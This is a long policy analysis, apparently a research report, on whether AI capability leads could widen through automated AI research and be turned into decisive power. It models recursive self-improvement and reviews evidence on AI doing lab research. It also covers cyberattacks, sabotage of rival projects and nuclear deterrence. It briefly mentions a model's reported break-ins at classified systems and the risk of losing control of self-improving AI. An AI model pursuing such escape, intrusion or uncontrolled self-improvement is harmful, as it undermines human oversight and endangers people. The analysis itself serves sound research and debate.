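| 12 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 5.4 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.29 | about 0.36 | 4.9 |

When the leader reaches 1, a follower exactly six months behind is at 0.29, where the leader was at month 12. The gap between them has grown about twelvefold, from 0.06 to 0.71, even though the follower is still six months behind. Growing compute alone would have widened the gap only 2.8-fold over an 18-month takeoff. The rest of the increase comes from better AI making research more productive.

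Gan's follower does slightly better, gaining more than a month on the leader, but the capability gap still grows about elevenfold, to 0.64. The leader's AI now does research ten times as fast as at the start of the takeoff, and the follower's a little over twice as fast. Gan calculates that the time the follower would need to catch up with a halted leader has nevertheless fallen from 12.0 to 9.9 months.

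Gan assumes the important inputs, so none of this is a forecast. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* supplies the 18-month takeoff, a US lead over China of four to eight months, and an estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group presents the takeoff length as an example and the other two figures as its own judgements. Gan chose the tenfold rise in research productivity and the growth rate of compute.

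Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured this share either; it is the value needed to make a six-month lag consistent with a 12-month catch-up time. In the constant-speed version, a four-month lead with the same catch-up time would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%.

The share may well be too high. Gan notes that his follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. Many Chinese companies have about a tenth of the leaders' compute. By Gan's rule, that should give them about a third of the leader's research speed, but his follower has only 13%. When Gan gives the follower 27% of the leader's research speed and keeps it six months behind, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 9.1. At 42%, it falls to 7.6 months.

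The length of the takeoff makes little difference to the final gap. If the takeoff lasts 36 months and everything else about the leader stays the same, the final gap for a follower exactly six months behind is 0.60 instead of 0.71. This is because the gap opens mainly in the last few months, when progress is fastest, and those months are much the same in a longer takeoff.

Diffusion makes a far larger difference. If it stopped completely on the first day, Gan's follower would still be below 0 when the leader reached 1, and would be about 19 months behind. The gap would be that large because this follower does so little research of its own. A follower with half the leader's compute would stay exactly six months behind even if it learned nothing from the leader, since it would always have the compute that the leader had six months earlier.

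### When a lead of months becomes large

The gap in Gan's model grows because the leader's capability doubles in less and less time. If the doubling time were constant, a six-month lead would put the leader ahead by the same factor at the end of the takeoff as at the beginning. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies the same reasoning to national economies, where a rising growth rate would turn a small initial lead into an ever larger one.

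Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI could sustain such acceleration by itself, with no increase in researchers or compute. Their condition concerns algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less compute to train a model of a given ability. Let E be the percentage by which further progress speeds up when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. E has two parts:

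E = effect of existing discoveries on new ones + effect of more capable AI on new discoveries

The first part is usually below 1, because the easiest discoveries come first. The second part exists because better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Growth slows down if E is below 1, is exponential if E equals 1, and accelerates by itself if E is above 1.

The same threshold determines what happens to a lead. Suppose two identical developers start six months apart, each with a fixed number of researchers and amount of compute. Algorithmic efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it every six months. The table shows the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's.

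| Months since the leader started | E = 0.5 | E = 1 | E = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 2 | 31 |

With E at 1.5, the formula reaches infinity after about 17 months, so something would have to slow progress before then. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks, including human researchers, data, and the compute for experiments. They also warn that acceleration at one moment need not continue indefinitely. By their very rough calibration, E has not yet passed 1. They estimate that a one-point rise in the ECI makes AI research about 9% more productive. Self-sustaining acceleration would need about 15%, though the 9% figure seems to be rising.

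Progress can accelerate even below that threshold if compute keeps growing, as it does in Gan's model. The leader then depends on a supply of new chips, and it can keep its lead more easily if the follower can't get as many.

Acceleration also has to come mostly from work that the leader can keep to itself. Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage. That is far below the majority that his critics had demanded, but far above the 10% in his example of the wind. A leader that automated its research could raise its share by running far more AI researchers than anyone else and no longer publishing their results. If several labs automated their research at about the same time, each would have a smaller share, and the result would be closer to the example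 of the two cars.

A large lead in capability may not last long. Suppose progress levelled off when Gan's leader reached 1. A follower exactly six months behind would catch up six months later, and the gap would be more than half the index for only about four months. A leader that wanted a lasting advantage would have to either use those months to stop its rivals or keep accelerating.

The leading lab would also need to be ahead in the right abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most economic work requires. Research into algorithms could speed up much more than research in other fields, which may depend more on data or physical experiments. A lab's algorithms could then be 30 times as efficient as a rival's, while the lab is only slightly better at designing drugs or weapons.

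## Whether automated research is already widening leads

In the takeoff models of Bostrom, Kokotajlo and Gan, the leader can widen its lead once AI does its research. AI already does a good deal of the research at the leading labs, but there is no agreed measure of how much. Anthropic has published the most about this, so most of the evidence is about that one company.

### How much of the work AI does

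Code is the easiest part of automated research to measure. According to Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company added in September. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's average engineer was producing eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025.

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described two situations that would each produce the eightfold rise. In one, AI makes coding at least 23 times faster, but researchers need only some extra code and spend the saved time on other work. In the other, AI speeds up coding much less, but extra code is so valuable that researchers write much more of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint at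 Anthropic, which is an example of Amdahl's law. If coding took half of a project's time and now takes none, the project still goes only twice as fast.

People who use AI at work report smaller gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in the value of the work was only 1.4-fold to twofold. METR gave reasons to think even these answers were too high.

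Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. Its September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, puts the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings come from Anthropic's own models, so Claude is in effect grading itself, which makes the rise more credible than the level. The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

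### Whether AI chooses good experiments

A lab can hand its research over to AI only if the AI has research taste, the ability to pick worthwhile problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested experimental design and interpretation in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data, and recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. The experts and the AI models being tested described their experiments in words instead of writing code. The same AI coding agent carried out everyone's experiments on one chip, with a limit of 40 hours of computing.

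A model's score is its compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the best expert needed ÷ compute the model needed for the same result

Claude Opus 5.5 scored a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed less than half as much compute as the best expert on each task. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

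Other results from the experiment are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of compute, doubled about every 15 months throughout, without accelerating. Real research problems rarely come with a clear score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the multiplier of the slightly older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. They also examined 540 of the models' submissions and found no component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may have been too short for invention.

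TasteVal does not test how well models choose problems, and they still seem to be worse than people at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI proposals with papers people published in four fields of AI research. The models fell well short, mainly because they had trouble turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. Both tests reward agreement with people, so they would also penalise a model with better ideas than its judges.

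### Whether progress has sped up

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data that included the scores of unreleased models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

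The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers.

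Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The public frontier fits that explanation fairly well. Epoch AI's straight line through the frontier models up to June 2026, extended to the start of September, reaches 165.3, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166.

Faster progress also does not necessarily lengthen anyone's lead. Epoch AI found that progress had already sped up with the first reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined. But the leading companies are still about as far apart in time as before.

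### Growth rates by developer

If automation is widening leads, the labs that automate the most research should be improving fastest. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year, compared with 16.2 for Zhipu, 14.3 for OpenAI and 13.8 for Moonshot. Excluding Mythos Preview, the estimate for Anthropic was 18.1.

A single model, whose score is an estimate, therefore accounts for seven of the 25 points. The higher rate has also overestimated later releases. At that rate, Anthropic would have gone from Mythos Preview's estimated 161 in April to about 171 by September, but Fable 5.1 scored 164. Anthropic may have had a better model that it hadn't released.

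The table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare each developer's best released model at the end of 2025 with its best in mid-August 2026.

| Developer | Best ECI, end of 2025 | Best ECI, mid-August 2026 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 155.1 | 161.7 | 7 |
| Google | 153.1 | 157.1 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 150.0 | 162.5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek | 146.5 | 155.2 | 9 |
| Moonshot | 146.1 | 157.3 | 11 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 156.4 | 12 |
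| Zhipu | 143.9 | 152.0 | 8 |

Anthropic gained the most, but it started five points behind OpenAI. Apart from Google, every developer that started behind OpenAI gained more than OpenAI did. This looks more like the catching up that Raman and colleagues found on LM Arena than a leader extending its lead.

The comparison is sensitive to the choice of dates and to errors in the scores. Including GPT-6 Astra, which came out about three weeks after the period ended, would raise OpenAI's gain from 7 points to 11. Over a period this short, a two-point error in one score changes the yearly rate by about three points. Most of the differences between developers are too small to interpret.

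Most of the gaps have hardly changed. OpenAI was 2 points ahead of the second-best company at the end of 2025 and again in September 2026. The best American model was 8.6 points ahead of the best Chinese one at the end of 2025, and 8.7 points ahead after Astra's release. The gap between first and third place grew from about 5 points to almost 9, but only when Astra came out. On a different index, Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three points of the best closed model in October, so that increase may have been temporary.

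### When faster research feeds on itself

Automation might not have widened leads yet because the feedback is still weak. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends largely on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

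Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one. Dividing the extra effort by the extra researchers gives:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice the effort, but twice as many researchers are available, so it takes just as long. If r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the one before. If r is below 1, each is slower and the acceleration fades. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first one takes six months.

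| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 months | 87 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months |
| 2 | 1.5 months | 8 days |

In 2025, Forethought researchers gave a central estimate for r of about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Epoch AI had earlier estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. These figures do not establish whether r is above or below 1 for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration uses the same threshold, and by their rough calibration AI research had not yet reached it.

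When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the share of simulations in which better research taste alone keeps progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these figures naive extrapolations because they depend on a trend from eight small tasks continuing and applying to frontier research.

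### Whether chips are the bottleneck

The simple version of the argument leaves out the chips researchers need to test their ideas. Experiments already take up most of the labs' compute. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers, without adding chips for experiments, multiplies research output by 2^s, with s between 0 and 1. Progress then accelerates only if r × s is above 1. If r is 1.2, s has to be above 0.83. If s is only 0.5, r has to be above 2.

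Nobody has measured s directly, but people have guessed how many times faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about five, and puts the AI Futures Project's figure at about eight. Anthropic's estimate was about 40, roughly ten times the gain it had observed.

METR's findings fit the lower estimates better. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it has sped up progress about 1.7-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to produce that gain on Redwood's estimate, and about 18 times as fast on Anthropic's. The first figure is much closer to what people report, but METR's estimate is too uncertain to settle the dispute.

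Better research taste can partly make up for a shortage of chips, because a researcher who chooses better experiments can run fewer. Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect to Cunningham and colleagues' model. With it, progress in a fully automated lab would keep accelerating on its own under most plausible values of the model's parameters. It would not do so if a third of the research budget still went to people and more than about 30% went to experiments. The leading labs are probably closer to this second case, since Claude leads only about a quarter of Anthropic's research.

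### Who gains from automation

Followers are automating their research too. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar models and large amounts of compute, so automation should speed both up about equally. Their relative positions could then stay about the same, even if both improve far faster than before.

A follower with fewer chips is worse off if its models are also older, because older models use experimental compute less efficiently. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 ECI points. Kimi K3 is 5 points below Fable 5, so on that trend it should use experimental compute less than half as efficiently. The faster trend also makes a constant lag a bigger disadvantage. When the multiplier doubled every 14 months, a model six months behind was about three-quarters as efficient as the leader. At a doubling every three months, it is a quarter as efficient.

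A tenfold advantage in chips, combined with models that are four times as efficient, would give the leader 40 times as much effective compute for experiments. Under Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles research speed, the leader's own research would go about six times as fast as the follower's, compared with about three times as fast with the chip advantage alone. These figures are only illustrative, because frontier research may not follow TasteVal's trend and followers also learn from the leader.

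Running a model for longer makes up only part of the difference. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 do more thinking between experiments, which raised its efficiency by an estimated 38% and the total cost by 53%. The gain equaled 1.4 months of progress on their trend and could have been due to chance. Epoch AI adds that some discoveries, including the transformer, save more compute at larger scales, so a rival that copies them benefits less if it trains smaller models.

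However, a follower can use the leader's public models for its own research if it can get access to them. Its automated researchers are then behind the leader's only by the delay between development and release. Discoveries also still spread, although the leaders are trying to slow this down. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it expects competitors to find details of its automated research useful.

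### What would show a break

Outsiders may be late to notice an acceleration in AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below 2, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance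 or to rule out.

Several observations would still be hard to explain as more of the same:

- One company stays ahead of every rival on the ECI for more than a year. GPT-4's lead of 11.6 months is the longest so far.
- The gap between the best and second-best companies, about 2 points in September 2026, grows over several releases in a row.
- A new leading Chinese model is 15 or more points behind on the day it comes out. Between January and July 2026, such models were 5 to 9 points behind.
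- The company in first place also improves fastest for a year or more. In 2026 the largest gains have mostly gone to developers that started behind.
- One company's models rise above Epoch AI's 90% range for the end of 2026, which runs from 166 to 176, and its rivals' models do not.

A wider gap between the United States and China would be ambiguous evidence that automated research is widening leads, because chip restrictions or better defences against distillation could also cause it. A growing gap between two American labs with similar amounts of compute would be stronger evidence.

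Comparable data on unreleased models would help most. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI had already published its own. If the labs kept publishing these figures for new internal models, calculated on the same text, outsiders could see whether one lab was pulling away before it released anything. However, the figures would miss any lead that came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining.

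## Turning a capability lead into lasting power

A developer or country that is far ahead in AI for only a few months has to use its lead within those months. Conversion time is how long it needs to turn better AI into power that its rivals can no longer undo. As a rule of thumb, the lead can be decisive only if:

conversion time < lead time

Rivals may not need to catch up with the leader to stop it from dominating them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that no single step in capability may give a decisive strategic advantage. A country might be able to dominate rivals that are 15 steps behind but not rivals that are one step behind. If so, the leader would lose its chance to dominate as soon as its rivals got close.

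AI can shorten the conversion, but mainly the parts that consist of thinking:

conversion time = research time ÷ speed-up + time to build and test

Suppose a new weapon normally takes eight years of research and two years of building and testing. If AI makes the research 100 times faster, the weapon still takes 25 months. A rival six months behind on the same path will have the weapon six months after the leader, so the leader has to win within that half-year. The rival also has the two years of building and testing to notice the project, steal the design or prepare a defence.

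An intelligence explosion would speed up the research, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it would also make developers more likely to lose control of their AI. If they lost control, no country would have the advantage.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and interference

Manufacturing is the main delay in fielding new weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, imagine a country with AGI deploying millions of combat drones, each flown by an expert AI pilot. The country could copy the pilot in minutes, but it would still have to manufacture the drones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies that suggests AI is unlikely to produce military dominance quickly. They add that robotics, which could speed up manufacturing, has progressed comparatively slowly. Gaining military dominance would be much faster if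 better software could transform the weapons a country already has, or if a handful of new weapons were enough.

Cyberattacks need no factories and can take only hours, as Claude Mythos Preview's reported break-ins at classified American systems suggest. But breaking into a system is easier than keeping control of it. Victims can disconnect their machines, restore backups and fix the flaw, and some of the most important targets are offline. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons are not networked, although an attacker might still hack the systems that transmit launch orders. A cyberattack would be decisive only if it disabled a rival's armed forces and AI projects at once and kept them disabled until the leader had secured its position by other means.

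A leader can also lengthen its lead by interfering with rivals' projects. A leader that is six months ahead and sets its rival back another six has a one-year lead. Methods include hacking, corrupting the rival's models and, at the extreme, destroying data centres or chip factories. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* objects that the victim can rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* questions what a few months of sabotage would achieve. A delay that short could still matter a lot if the leader is only a few months ahead. But the leader might have to attack repeatedly, and each attack could start a war.

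### Decisive economic advantage

A leader could also outgrow its rivals. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models competition between two economies with AI that can replace human workers. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when its early lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter strategically. Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could turn this advantage into political or military dominance.

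The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its AI (x), in how widely its economy uses AI (z) and in hardware (h). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. Once any initial head start is over, the equations are:

change in x = λₓx + β × (gap in AI use that hardware allows)

change in z = λ_z z + ρx − (a penalty if z exceeds h)

change in h = λₕh + μ × (income gap)

When λ is negative, a gap tends to close by itself, and at −0.14 it halves every five years. The other terms can widen the gaps. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it (β), better AI leads to wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

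Under the model's main assumptions, the lead grows if any of these conditions holds:

- λₓ is above zero, so better AI speeds up its own improvement enough to outweigh imitation by the follower.
- Hardware is plentiful and βρ > λₓλ_z, so the feedback between learning and use outweighs the forces that close the gaps.
- Hardware is scarce and βμ > λₓ(λₕ + μ), so reinvestment in hardware outweighs those forces.

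For example, suppose hardware is plentiful and λₓ and λ_z are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81, which is above 0.04, and the lead grows. If β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, their product is 0.005, which is below 0.04, and the lead fades.

None of these conditions depends on the size of the initial lead. Whether a lead starts at weeks or years, it would grow if feedback is strong and fade if feedback is weak. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different assumptions, each covering 20 years. The table shows the results when investment responds quickly to differences in productivity.

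| Head start | Lead fades | Lead grows, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more common but hardly changes how often the lead fades. These percentages depend on the range of λₓ Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities of real-world outcomes. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the simulations had self-improving AI, which guarantees a growing lead in this model. Those simulations produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps.

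Even with self-improving AI, a 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to develop. That is far longer than any lead measured so far, so the economic route depends on the lead growing during that time. The delay also gives the follower years to respond. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then restricts the leader's access to chips and hampers its hardware investment. A medium-strength version prevented a 100-fold gap in only 6% of the cases with self-improving AI, but in about two-thirds of the cases without it. Acting earlier generally worked better.

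### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. The monopoly did not become lasting dominance, partly because building a usable arsenal took most of that time.

According to the study *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, America had two nuclear weapons in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and those had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948 and ordered a simulated attack, no crew hit its target.

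American planners did not expect nuclear weapons to win a war by themselves. The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, and American intelligence thought it could overrun continental Europe in about six months. The plan was to retreat and slowly bomb Soviet industry and armed forces while raising a large army. A contributor to *the abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, guesses that a first strike was also politically unacceptable, because it would have killed millions of people without being self-defence.

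The monopoly still gave the United States some influence. Stalin dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan and withdrew Soviet troops from Iran. In June 1948 he cut the land routes to West Berlin, but when the Americans got around the blockade, he accepted defeat rather than escalate. The study attributes this caution partly to American nuclear weapons, though it found little direct evidence of how they affected Soviet decisions during the Berlin crisis. The weapons did not prevent the blockade or stop the Soviet bomb programme.

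American leaders also did not know how much time they had. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* says the Soviet test surprised even people whose forecasts had been basically right.

A lead in AI could turn into lasting power more quickly than a lead in nuclear weapons. Copies of a model need no assembly, so a developer can run as many as its chips allow on the first day. AI can also speed up AI research and perhaps weapons production, whereas an atomic bomb could not help design the next one. AI might also let a government disable a rival's forces without killing millions of people, which would remove one reason for restraint.

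Other differences make an AI lead harder to turn into lasting power. Leads in AI have mostly lasted months, and theft could close a gap in AI much faster than it did for the Soviet bomb. China and Russia already have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked during the American monopoly.

### Nuclear deterrence

Even a country far behind in AI may be able to use nuclear weapons to destroy an attacker. Goldstein and Salib doubt that AGI could easily take this ability away. Nuclear weapons use old, simple technology, and some are on submarines hidden deep in the ocean. Better sensors would still have to detect a submarine's faint noise in churning seawater. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects superintelligence to locate the weapons and disable them with swarms of tiny drones.

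A country that feared losing its deterrent could let more people order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone regularly tells it not to. Either measure would make a disarming attack harder but an accidental nuclear war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's view that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome such countermeasures. The paper warns that fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

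Nuclear deterrence protects only what a country would risk nuclear war to defend. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib think a country with AGI could win conflicts of this kind around the world while leaving other nuclear powers' own territory alone. It would then have far more influence than its rivals, but not a decisive strategic advantage.

### Coalitions against the leader

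Countries that are behind could also pool their chips and researchers. Suppose four of them each have a tenth of the leader's compute. Under Gan's rule linking compute to research speed, each would work at about a third of the leader's speed on its own, and the four would reach almost two-thirds by working together. Lagging countries could also withhold materials, equipment or markets from the leader. Sytsma's model leaves out alliances, so it may overstate how easily a leader could outgrow everyone else.

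But a coalition starts with models only as good as its best member's, and governments may need more than a few months to agree to share their secrets. The leader could also divide the coalition by offering some members its technology or protection. In 1949, Western European countries allied with the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, because they feared the Soviet army more than they feared American power.

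### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a more direct defence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which any state that aggressively seeks to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that MAIM is stable only if each side can see what the other is developing and sabotage it.

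The main objection is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, likewise argues that the red lines are unclear and that rivals could not monitor them.

In a reply to Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the proposal suggests treating thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as a red line. The defender says such a project would probably take months and that rivals could detect it. But automated research may not have an obvious starting point. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew over several months, and outsiders learned of this only because the company published its estimate.

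The threat must also be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of attacking an American AI project. Mowshowitz adds that North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

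In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if a rival seemed about to gain an insurmountable advantage. They want to make such threats more predictable. Sabotage probably could not stop AI progress for good, since better algorithms and chips would eventually reduce the need for large data centres. But even a temporary delay could be enough against a leader who needs only a few more months.

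## What short leads imply for racing and for slowing down

Short leads can be an argument for or against safety rules. If a lead lasts only months, a country that drops its safety rules to get ahead may gain very little. But a country that is only months ahead can't slow down for long without losing first place, and people often cite this as a reason against safety rules.

### Whether speed buys a lasting lead

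In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines the belief that the national security benefit of every month gained through speed outweighs the risks oversight could prevent. He thinks it depends on three assumptions: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

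He argues against a lasting lead using evidence up to early 2025. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on LM Arena fell from 9.3% to 1.7% in 13 months, although the United States had about ten times as much AI compute. He attributes the narrowing to cheaper training, open publication, researchers changing jobs and the limited effect of export controls. He concludes that governments are accepting permanent risks for temporary benefits.

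Percentage gaps between LM Arena ratings mean very little, and China's lag in months has not shrunk as sharply as those gaps. Abiri's argument depends only on the weaker claim that leads last months, which the record supports. But a country can stay in first place much longer than it remains the only one with a given capability. The United States has been first since 2023, even though China has kept matching older American models. Abiri also concedes that the trade might be rational if a single year of superiority were decisive, so his argument does not rule out racing in a fast takeoff.

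The effect of safety rules on the lead also depends on how much they slow developers. If rules made American progress 5% slower for two years, the lead would shrink by a little over a month, so dropping the rules would preserve only that much.

### A lead that policy could lengthen

Anthropic also thinks the lead is short, but wants the US government to lengthen it. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) says the United States leads China by "at least several months". It argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, closing Chinese companies' access to advanced chips abroad and curbing distillation. China would then not match a major American advance in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies time to set rules. If China is close behind, Anthropic expects companies to cut safety testing and governments to hesitate over regulation.

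The formula that links a compute ratio to a lag gives a rough check on these figures. The paper cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much AI compute as China. If effective compute grows tenfold a year on both sides and the follower copies nothing, an elevenfold advantage produces a lead of about 12.5 months, and a 24-month lead would need a hundredfold advantage. The paper also cites a projection that Huawei will produce 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. If each country had only its own company's chips, that fiftyfold ratio would produce a lead of about 20 months.

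So the lower end of Anthropic's range is plausible, but the upper end would require China to lose nearly all its access to foreign chips. Both ends assume that Chinese companies can't make up for their chip shortage by copying or by using chips more efficiently. They have made up for it until now, which may be why they are about seven months behind rather than 12. Export controls cannot stop them from finding more efficient methods. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

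In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes seven of the paper's assumptions, including that the next two years will decide the competition. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and the paper moved that date to 2028. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, export controls are less useful and their side effects matter more. They might push China to build a chip industry that later controls could not restrict.

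Ding also rejects the claim that a government could put a new AI capability into military use within weeks. In his research on more than ten general-purpose technologies, adoption was slow. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He does not accept that China would be better than the United States at adopting AI if its models were nearly as good, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He is also unconvinced that a large American lead would make AI safer, and cites research in which adding competitors can raise or lower the danger, depending on how capable they are.

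His objection about timing looks weaker than it did in May, because METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. His point about adoption is stronger, although it applies less to hacking. Slow adoption would also weaken the case for racing, because neither side could do much with a two-year lead before it ended.

### Spending a lead

Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei has argued that a leader could use part of its lead for safety work instead of new capabilities. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, he said that if America were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. If America and China were level, he saw "no options", because America would have to worry about both unsafe Chinese AI and Chinese domination.

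The table shows the effect of a six-month halt if the follower keeps its speed.

| Lead before the halt | Lead after the halt | Share of the lead spent |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months | 25% |
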